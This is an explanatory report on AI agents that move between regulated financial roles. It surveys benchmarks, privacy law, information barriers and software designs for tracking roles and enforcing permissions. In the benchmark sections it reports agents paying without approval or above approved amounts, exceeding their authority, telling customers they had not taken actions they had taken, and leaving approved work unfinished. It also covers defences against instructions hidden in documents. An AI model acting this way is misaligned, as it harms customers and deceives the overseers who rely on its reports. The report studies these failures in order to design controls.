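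A model's recommendations affect what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook through either a search engine or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the books designated as sponsored. People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when the books were placed in search results. But *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that when the researchers offered people a dollar in place of the book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book. A customer has much more to regret with a three-year loan than with a free book.

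Researchers have also started to vary whom an agent represents, as Wadi and Ma do with a shopping agent in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. A financial version of their experiment would keep the customer and the two loans the same and change only whether the agent acted as an adviser, a broker or a lender. If the agent made the same recommendation in all three roles, that would be evidence that the role instruction did not affect the recommendation.

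A model may also have preferences that the firm did not give it. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a set of tests on coding agents, Claude chose software from its own maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time when it had a free choice, and OpenAI's Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. Codex mostly switched when told that the rival product was better, but Claude did not. These tests covered software tools and do not show that a model would favour a particular lender, but they give a firm reason to check its agent's recommendations even if the agent never sees commission data.

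## Following a role's rules while using tools

An agent can sound like a broker in every message and still break a broker's rules through a tool call, for example by sending a customer's details to a lender without consent. Tests of how well an agent keeps to its role therefore need to cover its tool calls as well as its messages.

### What happens at a tool call

The firm's software gives the model a written policy and a list of tools, each with a short description and the inputs it needs. For each customer message, the model must work out which rules apply, then either reply or request a tool. A request is a line of structured text, such as "price_own_loan, amount 9000, months 36", and the result might be "APR 12.9%, payment 299.77".

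That request doesn't show which role the agent was acting in. An adviser may properly look up the rate on the firm's own loan, because it needs the rate to compare borrowing with selling the fund. The agent makes an error if it then writes "We can lend you £9,000 at 12.9%" instead of giving the recommendation it owes.

The tool may also do more than its name indicates. For instance, if "price_own_loan" runs a full credit decision, relaying a refusal to the applicant could trigger the US notice rules.

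A role error can enter at any stage of the process:

| Stage | Error in the invented example | Duty at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy | The agent applies the broker's "not unsuitable" standard to a recommendation to sell the fund | Adviser's suitability duty |
| Choosing a tool | It submits an application when the customer asked only for a comparison | Broker's duty to obtain consent |
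| Filling in the inputs | It counts the £12,000 investment account towards repayments, though the customer never offered it | Lender's affordability check |
| Using the result | It replaces the scoring system's reason for a refusal with a more plausible one | US lender's duty to give the true reasons |
| Finishing the work | It promises a half payment in August but never changes the schedule | Servicer's forbearance |

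### From shops and airlines to a bank

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later tests. It gave an agent a policy and tools for an online shop or an airline, and a second language model played the customer, following instructions the agent could not see. In one task, the customer wanted to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The benchmark had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with only one correct outcome under the policy. A program compared the final database with the correct one and checked that the agent had told the customer any facts they needed.

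GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Removing the policy from its instructions lowered its score by only about 4 points on the shop tasks, but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. The model had apparently completed most of the shop tasks by common sense, which helped much less with the airline's baggage and cancellation rules. Financial rules are more like the airline's, because an agent would not know from common sense that offering the firm's own loan is not broking, while sending the customer to a sister company's loan can be.

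Old scores may be unreliable. *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

A second version, τ²-bench, added telephone support tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The third version, from the AI company Sierra, corrected older tasks and added spoken conversations and tasks that require the agent to search company documents.

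*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) sets those document tasks at a simulated bank. Its 97 tasks include replacing cards, disputing transactions and choosing accounts. The bank's rules are spread across 698 documents, and 51 of its tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't use the tool it needs. An average task requires about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls.

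In March 2026 the best result was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave the models the necessary documents at the start, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, then Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best score has roughly doubled, although different organisations ran the two sets of tests.

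### The right result by the wrong procedure

Yao and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in scoring agents by the final database. An agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but the database looks the same as if it had asked.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score. Many breaches were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a more serious but rare breach in 17 of 1,368 trials, in which a shop's agent accessed product records before checking who the customer was. Thirteen of those trials received full marks.

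*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports that on CXBench, a benchmark of regulated customer service, 80.1% of the runs with the right outcome had followed a non-compliant process.

Many duties in the four roles concern procedure. If a broker's agent discloses the commission after the customer signs, the loan record may be identical to one from a properly run sale, so a firm that checks only completed loans could miss the breach.

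### Succeeding every time

An average score also hides how often the same request produces different results. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is:

*pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's overall score is the average across its tasks.

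Suppose an agent handles a missed-payment request correctly in 6 of 8 trials, a success rate of 75% on one attempt. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates on average when there are few trials.

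Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits code because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, whereas a lender cannot discard a conversation in which its agent mistreated a customer.

Consistency matters because the firm owes its duties to each customer separately. If an agent responds properly to 99% of messages about missed payments, and its errors are independent, the chance that it responds properly to 100 customers in a row is about 37%.

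The pattern of failures matters too. An agent that always completes three of four types of task and never completes the fourth scores 75% on average, and the firm can send the fourth type to staff. An agent that completes every type three times out of four has the same average, but the firm can't predict which customers it will fail.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows that current models are far from consistent on banking tasks. The benchmark has 50 tasks at two simulated banks, covering credit, payments, loan servicing and other work. Half are single assignments, and in the other half a simulated bank employee answers questions, approves actions and changes instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

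| Model | Single assignments, one attempt | Single assignments, all eight | Conversations, one attempt | Conversations, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

In the conversations, Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none of them in all eight attempts. Sol passed only 14 at least once, but it passed five of those every time. A firm choosing an agent for a narrow servicing job might reasonably prefer Sol if the job was one of those five tasks.

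The drop in these percentages from one attempt to eight is more informative than the percentages themselves, because it shows that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of how the agent will perform with the next customer. The percentages don't estimate how often a bank's agent would harm customers, since Rupawalla's tasks are demanding and some attempts failed because of a lost note in a file.

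### The commonest failures

Of 36 failures by GPT-4o on retail tasks in the original τ-bench, 55% involved giving a tool the wrong input or the customer the wrong information. Another 25% were wrong decisions, usually because the agent had misapplied the policy. In 19%, the agent completed only some parts of a request that had several.

In the banking version, about 23% of failures came from inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions, and about 14.5% from overlooking how the bank's products affect each other. Doing steps in the wrong order accounted for 5%, and failing to check customers' claims for 4%. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is open, so the agent needs to request the increase first, but many agents followed the customer's order.

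Models do better when the policy states outright which step comes first. Huyut ran four open-weight models through 156 cases at a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law, and varied the software around each model. The models almost never broke rules such as those that require checking identity before disclosing an account or checking a complex product's appropriateness before placing an order. Overall, they handled 87% to 92% of cases correctly, depending on the software.

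The models' main weakness was counting days. The bank's customers had 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and the models handled only 67% to 71% of those cases correctly. UK borrowers normally have a 14-day right too, so the same error could occur at step 3 of the example. Huyut used mid-sized models with extended reasoning turned off, and stronger models may count better. However, ordinary software can calculate the deadline instead.

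Some agents in Bank-World acted without authority. Rupawalla checked nine tasks that required approval for a payment, counting only the attempts in which the agent paid. Gemini paid without approval or above the approved amount in 17 of 64 attempts, and Opus paid without approval in 11 of 61. Sol's payment did not match the approval in 13 of 63 attempts, including five in which it paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. Grok had no mismatches in 67 attempts but a low overall score, so ranking the models by overall score would not have identified the safest one for this duty.

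The agents also left work unfinished. They reached an acceptable decision in 574 attempts at single assignments, but in 173 of those, or 30%, they did not complete the actions the decision required. In one loan-servicing case, Grok correctly reported an approved fee waiver of $138.40 but left instructions that allowed a waiver of $250. A borrower in arrears could have the same problem if the agent agreed to a half payment but the payment system still collected the full amount.

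Finally, agents can misreport their actions to customers. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent took the action and then told the customer that it hadn't. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal from a loan and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed and it couldn't help. A supervisor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's second message was scripted as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denials, so the exact share is uncertain.

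### Permissions attached to a role

Another group of tests measures whether a model respects limits that depend on someone's role. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave models a database, a question and the permissions of one of four roles. The first role could see everything, and the others only some tables or columns. The model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

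The researchers scored refusals with F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

With a few examples in its instructions, Llama 3.1 had a precision of 99.6% on one set of databases, meaning that almost every refusal was correct. Its recall was only 56.8%, so it let through 43% of the requests it should have refused.

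Longer policies made every system less reliable. GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones. With a second step that checked each query, it fell from 0.90 to 0.69. These are small models by current standards, but the result is a reason to doubt the simplest design for the invented example, which puts the rules for all four roles into one prompt. Klisura and colleagues also note that in OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark of permissions in organisations, even GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules interacted.

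Training a model on permissions helps, as long as the role label isn't broken. One system in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reached 97% accuracy overall but only 43% when the label was broken.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the pricing tool problem, where the same call is proper in one role and improper in another. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single field, and the agent should carry out a request in one scenario and refuse the identical request in the other. When the software gave the models no information about who had authorised what, they handled both scenarios correctly in 5.8% of pairs and carried out the request both times in 55%.

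The score rose to 49% when the software labelled the source of each tool result and listed what the user was allowed to do. Much of the original failure therefore came from missing information, which a firm can supply. But even with the labels, the models failed 37% of the authorised requests on average. A lender whose agent made that kind of error could refuse a customer a payment arrangement they were entitled to.

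SudoBench concerns attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document by an outsider, but agents also exceed their authority without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and that ordinary pressures caused more of these cases than malicious instructions. Having the agent ask the person in charge before finishing helped. Software outside the model can also block a forbidden tool call. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), models sometimes selected the wrong role, but no forbidden action went through.

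### How far shop and airline results carry over

The basic skills carry over well from shop tasks to regulated work. An agent that enters the wrong item number in a shop may also enter the wrong income in an affordability check. Agents left requests half-finished in 2024, and they did so again in the 2026 banking tests. A poor score on shop tasks is therefore a good reason not to give an agent a regulated role.

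A high score on shop tasks is weak evidence that an agent is ready to act as a financial adviser. Each shop task has one correct outcome, whereas two competent advisers could recommend different suitable funds to the same client. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, partly addresses this by giving no marks to any conversation that contains a serious breach, such as urging a cautious client to borrow to invest. This is closer to how a regulator would judge an adviser, since good advice to one client does not offset unsuitable advice to another.

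The simulated customers are also too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same τ-bench tasks. The models gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A real customer who is about to miss a payment may be embarrassed, vague or angry, and the servicer has to draw out what they have not said to meet its duties.

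Simulated customers also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in which simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the gap between many competing products. A firm that must show good outcomes for all its customers would need to test its agent with real people from each group.

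None of these tests appears to change the agent's own role partway through. The closest is a Bank-World task in which the employee changes the instructions after work has begun. Opus and Grok applied the change to every record in all eight attempts, Gemini did so in seven and Sol in four. When the agent in the example moves from broker to lender, it would likewise have to update the application, the disclosures and any request still open with an outside lender.

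## Information learned in one role and used in another

An agent that changes role keeps whatever the customer has told it, unless its software removes the text. Suppose the customer in the invented example kept the £12,000 investment account and borrowed £9,000 from the firm. In June they tell the agent, which is acting as servicer, "I've lost my job." In August they ask it for another £2,000, and then whether to sell the fund. The law forbids some uses of the June message, allows others and requires a few.

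| Use of the June message | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Considering lower payments on the existing loan | Required | Allowed; some duties for mortgages |
| Checking whether the customer can afford another £2,000 | Required | Allowed; required for mortgages and credit cards |
| Advising on the fund | Required | Required of an investment adviser |
| Picking the customer out for a loan advertisement | Probably forbidden | Allowed within limits; affiliates must generally offer an opt-out |
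| Telling a sister company or an outside retailer | Forbidden without consent or another legal ground | Usually allowed after notice and a chance to opt out |

### What the law says about reusing a fact

The new loan, at 12.9% APR over two years, would add about £94 a month to the £300 the customer already pays. A UK affordability check includes what the lender already knows, so the firm can't rely on last year's payslip.

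UK data protection law bars a firm that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the setting in which the firm collected the data, its sensitivity, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Checking the affordability of a loan the customer has requested should easily count as compatible, partly because FCA rules require the check. Advertising a loan to someone because they asked for help with their debts is much harder to defend. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that limits on purpose, storage and the amount of data apply to AI agents.

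The lender also needs only part of what the servicer may hear. If the customer adds that they lost the job because of depression, the lender needs to know their income for the affordability check, but not the diagnosis. The diagnosis is health data, and processing it requires a further legal ground.

In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), the Court of Appeal held that banks must keep customers' affairs confidential, with exceptions such as consent and legal compulsion. A bank manager had rung a customer's employer about an overdraft and mentioned that the customer was betting, and the employer then declined to renew the customer's contract. The duty mainly restricts disclosure outside the company, so it matters more when a sister company makes the loan than when one company performs every role.

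US law also depends heavily on which company holds the information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act largely lets a lender use what it learned from its own dealings with a customer. Before the lender passes other information, such as a statement about the customer's job, to an affiliate for credit decisions, it must notify the customer and offer a chance to opt out. Otherwise regulators may treat the lender as a credit bureau. An affiliate that refuses credit because of such information must tell the customer and, if asked, disclose the nature of the information.

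The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires notice and an opt-out before a financial firm shares private information with most outside companies. It makes an exception for sharing data with a servicer, which may use the data only for servicing. A US lender may count the lost wages against the August application, but it can't discount unemployment benefits merely because they are public assistance.

### Forgetting can also breach a duty

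A firm can't solve the problem by wiping the agent's memory after each conversation. Without the June message, the agent could approve the £2,000 in August based on a salary that the firm knows has stopped. It could also advise the customer to keep the fund for five years when they may need the money for rent.

Keeping the message forever creates the opposite problem. If the customer finds work in September, an undated note reading "unemployed" could lead to a loan being refused the following spring. UK law requires firms to keep personal data accurate and to hold it no longer than necessary. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat remembered information as a separate state that raises its own questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention. A useful memory entry would therefore record when the agent learned the fact,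 in which role, and when to ask again.

### How human firms keep information apart

Firms with human staff use information barriers, also called Chinese walls, to separate people who hold a client's confidential information from people who must not learn it. The two groups use different files and often work in different rooms.

The leading UK case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), in which the House of Lords ruled against the accountants KPMG. While helping the prince with a lawsuit, KPMG had learned what he owned and through which companies. Between 1996 and 1998, 168 of its people worked on his affairs. About two months after that work ended, KPMG agreed to help Brunei's investment agency trace missing money, some of which had apparently gone to him.

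KPMG chose staff who said they knew nothing confidential about the prince. It put the London work in a separate building, used separate servers and deleted the earlier project's electronic files. The House of Lords still stopped the work. Lord Millett's starting point was that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm", so KPMG had to show that there was no real risk of a leak. It could not, because many people were involved and they rotated between projects. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the judgment called for physically separate departments and even separate dining areas.

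Three months later, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood*, the High Court judge Laddie (1999) took a more practical approach to a merger of two accountancy firms, one of which had been helping a group of investors sue the other. To him, the crucial question was "will the barriers work?", regardless of whether the firm built them before or after the problem arose. The merger could go ahead if three people who knew the investors' case had no professional contact with anyone connected with the other side and worked in different premises from them.

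A barrier protects confidences, but a firm still needs consent to act for and against the same current client. The firm in the example comes close to doing this in August, when it advises on the fund while waiting for its own loan to be repaid. FCA rules also let a firm with an established barrier withhold information from another part of its business, and the firm then doesn't count as knowing that information under some investment rules. This does not apply to the affordability rules, so a lender could not use a barrier to avoid learning about the job.

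### Why an agent has no barrier by default

KPMG's barrier depended on different people knowing different things. An AI agent has one context window, the text the model reads before each reply. Changing the instruction from "You are a servicer" to "You are a lender" doesn't remove the June message from that window. Shared memory extends the problem to later conversations, because the software may retrieve the June note whenever the customer mentions money.

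Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind*, a legal commentary, discusses the nearest human equivalent, an adviser who must keep two clients' secrets apart in their own head. In *Omega Trust v Wright Son & Pepper*, solicitors knew that a former client, Mr Sharif, had not paid their fees. They then acted for a lender that was about to make a loan, personally guaranteed by Sharif, to a company he controlled. The company never repaid the loan. The judge held that the solicitors did not have to tell the lender what they knew, but that because they knew it, they were negligent not to run a £1 bankruptcy search on Sharif.

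According to the commentary, this was wrong because an adviser should not use a client's confidence against that client. For an agent, though, it is useful to distinguish between revealing a fact and checking it. In August, the agent acting as lender can ask, "Has your income changed since last year?" The customer then knows that the answer will affect a loan application. If they say no, the firm still can't ignore the June message, but it can raise the discrepancy openly.

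A model has an advantage over KPMG's staff because it does not ordinarily retain information from one conversation to the next. A new session that never receives the June message cannot use it, so the firm has to decide what information each session may access.

### The Brewer–Nash rules

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the barrier into rules that a computer can enforce. In its example, a market analyst may advise a bank and an oil company but not two competing oil companies. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The analyst may start with any file, but once they have read from one dataset, they may not open another in the same conflict class.

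Let *y(o)* be the dataset that contains file *o*, and *x(o)* its conflict class. The read rule is:

*A reader may open o only if, for every file p they have already opened, x(p) ≠ x(o) or y(p) = y(o).*

An analyst who has read Oil Company A's file may read more about that company or open Bank A's file, but may not open Oil Company B's. If they had read Oil Company B's file first, they could not open Oil Company A's.

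Information can still leak indirectly. One analyst might copy a fact about Oil Company A into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could find it. A write rule prevents this:

*A reader may write to o only if they may open o, and every file they can read is either in o's dataset or sanitised.*

"Sanitised" means disguised so that nobody can tell which company the information concerns. Brewer and Nash proved that under these rules unsanitised information stays in its own dataset. The rules apply to the person, so opening a competitor's file with a different program doesn't avoid them. By the same reasoning, starting a second AI session creates no barrier if that session can read the first one's notes.

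To adapt the rules, treat each role's notes about the customer as a dataset and each session as a reader. The simplest version puts all the notes in one conflict class, so the firm needs at least one session for each set:

| Session | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servicer, June | Open the servicing notes and record the job loss | Allowed |
| Lender, August | Open the lending file, which shows last year's salary | Allowed |
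| Lender, August | Open the servicing notes | Refused |
| Adviser, August | Open the advice notes | Allowed |
| Adviser, August | Open the servicing notes | Refused |

Both refusals keep the June message confidential, but either could cause a breach, because the lender and the adviser would rely on a salary that the firm knows has stopped.

The mistake is to treat every pair of roles as a conflict. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) restate the model in modern terms and note that conflicts need not come in groups, since one dataset can conflict with two others that do not conflict with each other. The firm could therefore list forbidden pairs of datasets and block a session from opening a file only if the file's dataset forms such a pair with one the session has already read. The affordability check could then read the servicing notes, but the loan-pricing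 system could not combine the advice notes with the firm's profit targets.

The write rule would still cause trouble because, as Capozucca and colleagues explain, reading a second dataset removes the right to write to the first. An affordability session that had read both the servicing notes and the lending file could not record its decision in either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also considered the original rule very restrictive and proposed letting the set of conflicts change as information moves.

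Another solution is to pass on a sanitised result, such as "check income again". Brewer and Nash assumed that firms could sanitise information by hiding a company's identity, which won't work here because every role knows who the customer is. Even "check income again" reveals to the pricing system that something may have gone wrong.

### Contextual integrity

The Brewer–Nash rules take no account of why the customer mentioned the job. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) starts there. Under that theory, passing information on is proper only if it respects the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes each flow of information by five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes.

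In June the customer told the servicer about their employment so that it would adjust their payments. In August the servicer might pass the same fact to the lender to help it decide on a loan the customer had requested, which most borrowers would expect. If the servicer instead passed it on so that the lender could find people desperate enough to accept a high rate, the sharing would be improper, even though only the terms on which the fact was shared would have changed.

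The theory explains why one fact can have several lawful and unlawful uses, but it doesn't supply the norms. People may disagree about whether a bank's adviser should be told what its collections team knows. The law settles some of those disagreements, and the firm can settle others by asking the customer.

### Whether agents respect these norms

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested nine models on a simulated company's customer records. Without instructions about confidentiality, none refused more than 2.9% of requests for confidential information. When the researchers told them to decline such requests, refusal rates ranged from 1.7% to 62.9%.

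The instruction worked less well in longer conversations. GPT-4o mini refused 62.9% of single-message requests but 47.9% of those spread over several turns. The instruction also sometimes interfered with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on single-message tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 8.5%.

A direct request for private information gives an agent some warning, but agents can also reveal such information when nobody asks for it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 246 tasks on websites, giving agents conversations that mixed necessary facts with private ones. In one task, the agent only had to approve a software change, but its comment also revealed a colleague's upcoming absence.

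With the default set-up, agents leaked private information in 12% to 46% of tasks. Models often seemed more careful when asked whether a disclosure would be appropriate than they were in practice. Having another model filter the data first was ineffective, but telling the agent to reason about privacy reduced leaks significantly with little effect on its work.

Fu and colleagues found a clearer trade-off in 125 simulated workplace tasks. Each task normally included four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. Revealing any fact that should be withheld counted as a violation.

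| Model | Tasks with a violation | Needed facts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to reason about who should know what | 22.1% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. A servicing agent that behaved this way might keep the customer's diagnosis private but fail to pass on the job loss. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. When users listed information sources without first removing sensitive ones, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

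An agent told to use only necessary data can also still access the rest. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that such instructions reduced disclosure only partly and also lowered task completion. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) instead proposes a boundary outside the model that controls which audience a memory may reach. Even with that boundary, an agent may still infer a secret. For example, an agent that never sees the June message could still detect that salary payments have stopped. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for similar hidden privacy risks that build up across sessions.

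The benchmarks above that have published figures count disclosures to the wrong person. In the example, the customer already knows about the job, so the greater danger is that the firm uses the fact without telling the customer, perhaps by charging more or pushing harder for a sale. A firm could test for this by running the same loan application with and without the June message in memory, then comparing the price, the recommendation and the tone.

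### Labels that travel with the data

Software can track where information came from, so the firm doesn't have to rely on the model to handle it according to its source. Two systems from 2025 do this: FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Both are mainly meant to stop outsiders from controlling an agent through instructions hidden in emails or documents, but they can also restrict where private data goes.

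FIDES labels each piece of data with how far the system trusts it and who may receive it. When the model reads two pieces, anything it produces from them inherits both sets of restrictions. If *R(a)* is the set of permitted recipients of item *a*, then:

*R(a and b) = R(a) ∩ R(b)*

Suppose the servicer, the affordability check and the adviser may receive the June message, but only the adviser may receive the advice notes. Anything the agent writes after reading both can go only to the adviser, and the software would block a tool call that sent it to the pricing system.

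A few such combinations may leave no permitted recipient. FIDES reduces this problem by storing text in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. A separate model can inspect the hidden text and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

CaMeL instead has one model that receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from documents. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks each value's source and permitted recipients, and checks the firm's policy before every tool call. For the August loan, the program could fetch the servicing note, have the second model extract the employment status, and then send the status to the affordability check. If the program tried to send it to a marketing tool, the software would block the call.

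If the labels and policy are correct and every tool call passes through the check, the model cannot send the note to a forbidden tool, even by mistake. With this protection, however, the system may complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantees in place, while an unprotected system completed 84%. FIDES also completed a broad range of AgentDojo tasks. These tasks do not involve changes of regulated role, so the reduction in the invented workflow could be larger or smaller.

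Someone also has to choose the labels. If the June message had been "I've lost my job, should I sell the fund?", it would have been both a disclosure to the servicer and a request for advice. A classifier could label it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

Flow tracking also cannot show how an authorised reader uses a fact. The adviser is allowed to know about the job, and the software can confirm that only the adviser received the June message. But the software cannot show whether the agent recommended selling the fund because the customer needed money for rent or because the firm wanted its loan repaid.

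## Designs that keep track of the role

Ordinary software can store an agent's role, check it before each action and block any action that does not fit the role. These controls are needed because a firm cannot rely on the model to keep track of its role. A full design has five parts: a record of the role, a detector for role changes, a gate that checks the conditions for a change, tools that work only in the right role, and a log. Researchers have tested versions of some of these parts, but no published test appears to cover all five in a regulated workflow.

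### The role state

Software outside the model keeps a record, called the role state, of which regulated role is active. The model can read the record but has no tool for changing it. At every turn, the software copies the current role into the model's instructions so that the model does not have to rely on earlier messages.

A single field containing "lender" would not be enough, because duties from earlier roles can outlast those roles. When the firm in the invented example offers its own loan at 12.9%, the record might look like this:

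| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Active role | Lender |
| Company acting | The firm itself, under its lending permission |
| Duties still owed | Put right any known fault in the advice or the comparison |
| Consents | Credit check for £9,000 over 36 months |
| Open work | Loan offer awaiting the customer's decision |

The software fills in the company from the firm's product records, because the word "we" in a message does not show whether the lender is the firm or a sister company. The field for open work guards against a failure in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, where models adopted a new goal but kept shares they had bought for the old one.

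### Detecting a role switch

The agent's role is easier to detect when it calls a tool, because the firm can list in advance which role each tool belongs to. The software can then identify sending a customer's details to an outside lender as broking simply by checking the list. This works only if each tool does one thing, so the firm should split a tool that both quotes its loan rate and runs a credit decision.

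A change of role is harder to detect from wording. An agent can answer the same question with general information ("Some people sell investments to clear expensive debt") or personal advice ("On your income, I'd sell the fund"), so the detector has to check the agent's draft as well as the customer's message. A second language model can do this before the customer sees the reply.

*Agentic AI for Scaling Targeted Support* (Cummins, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector of this kind for UK pensions. The University of Strathclyde framework adds five specialised agents to a conversational pensions assistant. A Segmentation Agent places the customer in an approved group, and a Boundary Agent checks each draft for signs of individual advice and can require a revision or pass the case to a person. The other three check for customer vulnerability, control which policy documents the assistant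 uses, and keep the audit record.

In the proposed design, the Segmentation Agent follows simple fixed rules, because an agent that kept refining its groups could make them so narrow that a suggestion to the group became advice to one person. The Boundary Agent needs more context, because a conversation can drift into advice without any single sentence standing out.

Cummins and colleagues have not built or tested the framework. It also covers only the line between targeted support and advice, so a firm would have to extend it to broking, lending and servicing.

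### The gate and the tools

Before the agent switches roles, the gate checks that the firm has the right permission and has met the conditions for the new role. The table gives a UK version of these checks for the example.

| New role | What the gate requires | Tools that become available |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Permission for investment advice and debt counselling; an explanation of what the service covers | Read account data and fund details; look up loan rates |
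| Broker | Permission for credit broking; disclosure of the lenders covered and any commission | Search lenders anonymously; send details to a lender once the customer consents |
| Lender | Permission to lend; a reminder of the earlier advice and the £417 difference | Check affordability; create an agreement if the customer passes |
| Servicer | Permission to lend; nothing from the customer | Change the payment schedule; pause collection; refer to free debt advice |

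The gate should require proof that the software displayed the approved disclosure, and should not accept a model-generated statement that the commission was explained. This proof shows only that the disclosure was displayed, and customers may still misunderstand or ignore it.

A consent should also record the terms the customer agreed to. If the customer agrees to apply for a loan at 9.9% and the lender offers 11%, the old consent should lapse. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, built a comparable rule into a simulation. Each approval applied to a particular version of the evidence, and the software also checked the calculations and the limits in the client's mandate.

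With those checks in place, the model reached the specified decision in all 32 test conditions under each of three styles of instruction. The researchers did not test the model without the checks, so the results do not show how much the checks contributed. In a separate part of the simulation, the researchers left a client's liabilities out of the instructions. The software optimised correctly for the information it had, but two of the resulting decisions left the client short of cash. A gate therefore has to check that the required facts are present.

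The gate can cause a breach if it delays a role switch that must happen immediately. A message about a missed payment should therefore activate the servicer role at once, without a form, a budget or a confirmation.

Limits on tools are the firmest part of the design, because the software can refuse a call whatever the model writes, as it did in the *Progressive Skill Discovery* experiment. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, set out the principle as a difference between capability and authority. Let *D* be everything an agent could do. The software first removes whatever the firm's policy always forbids, leaving *D′*, and then removes whatever the current role and context do not authorise:

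*what the agent may do now = Authority(Policy(D))*

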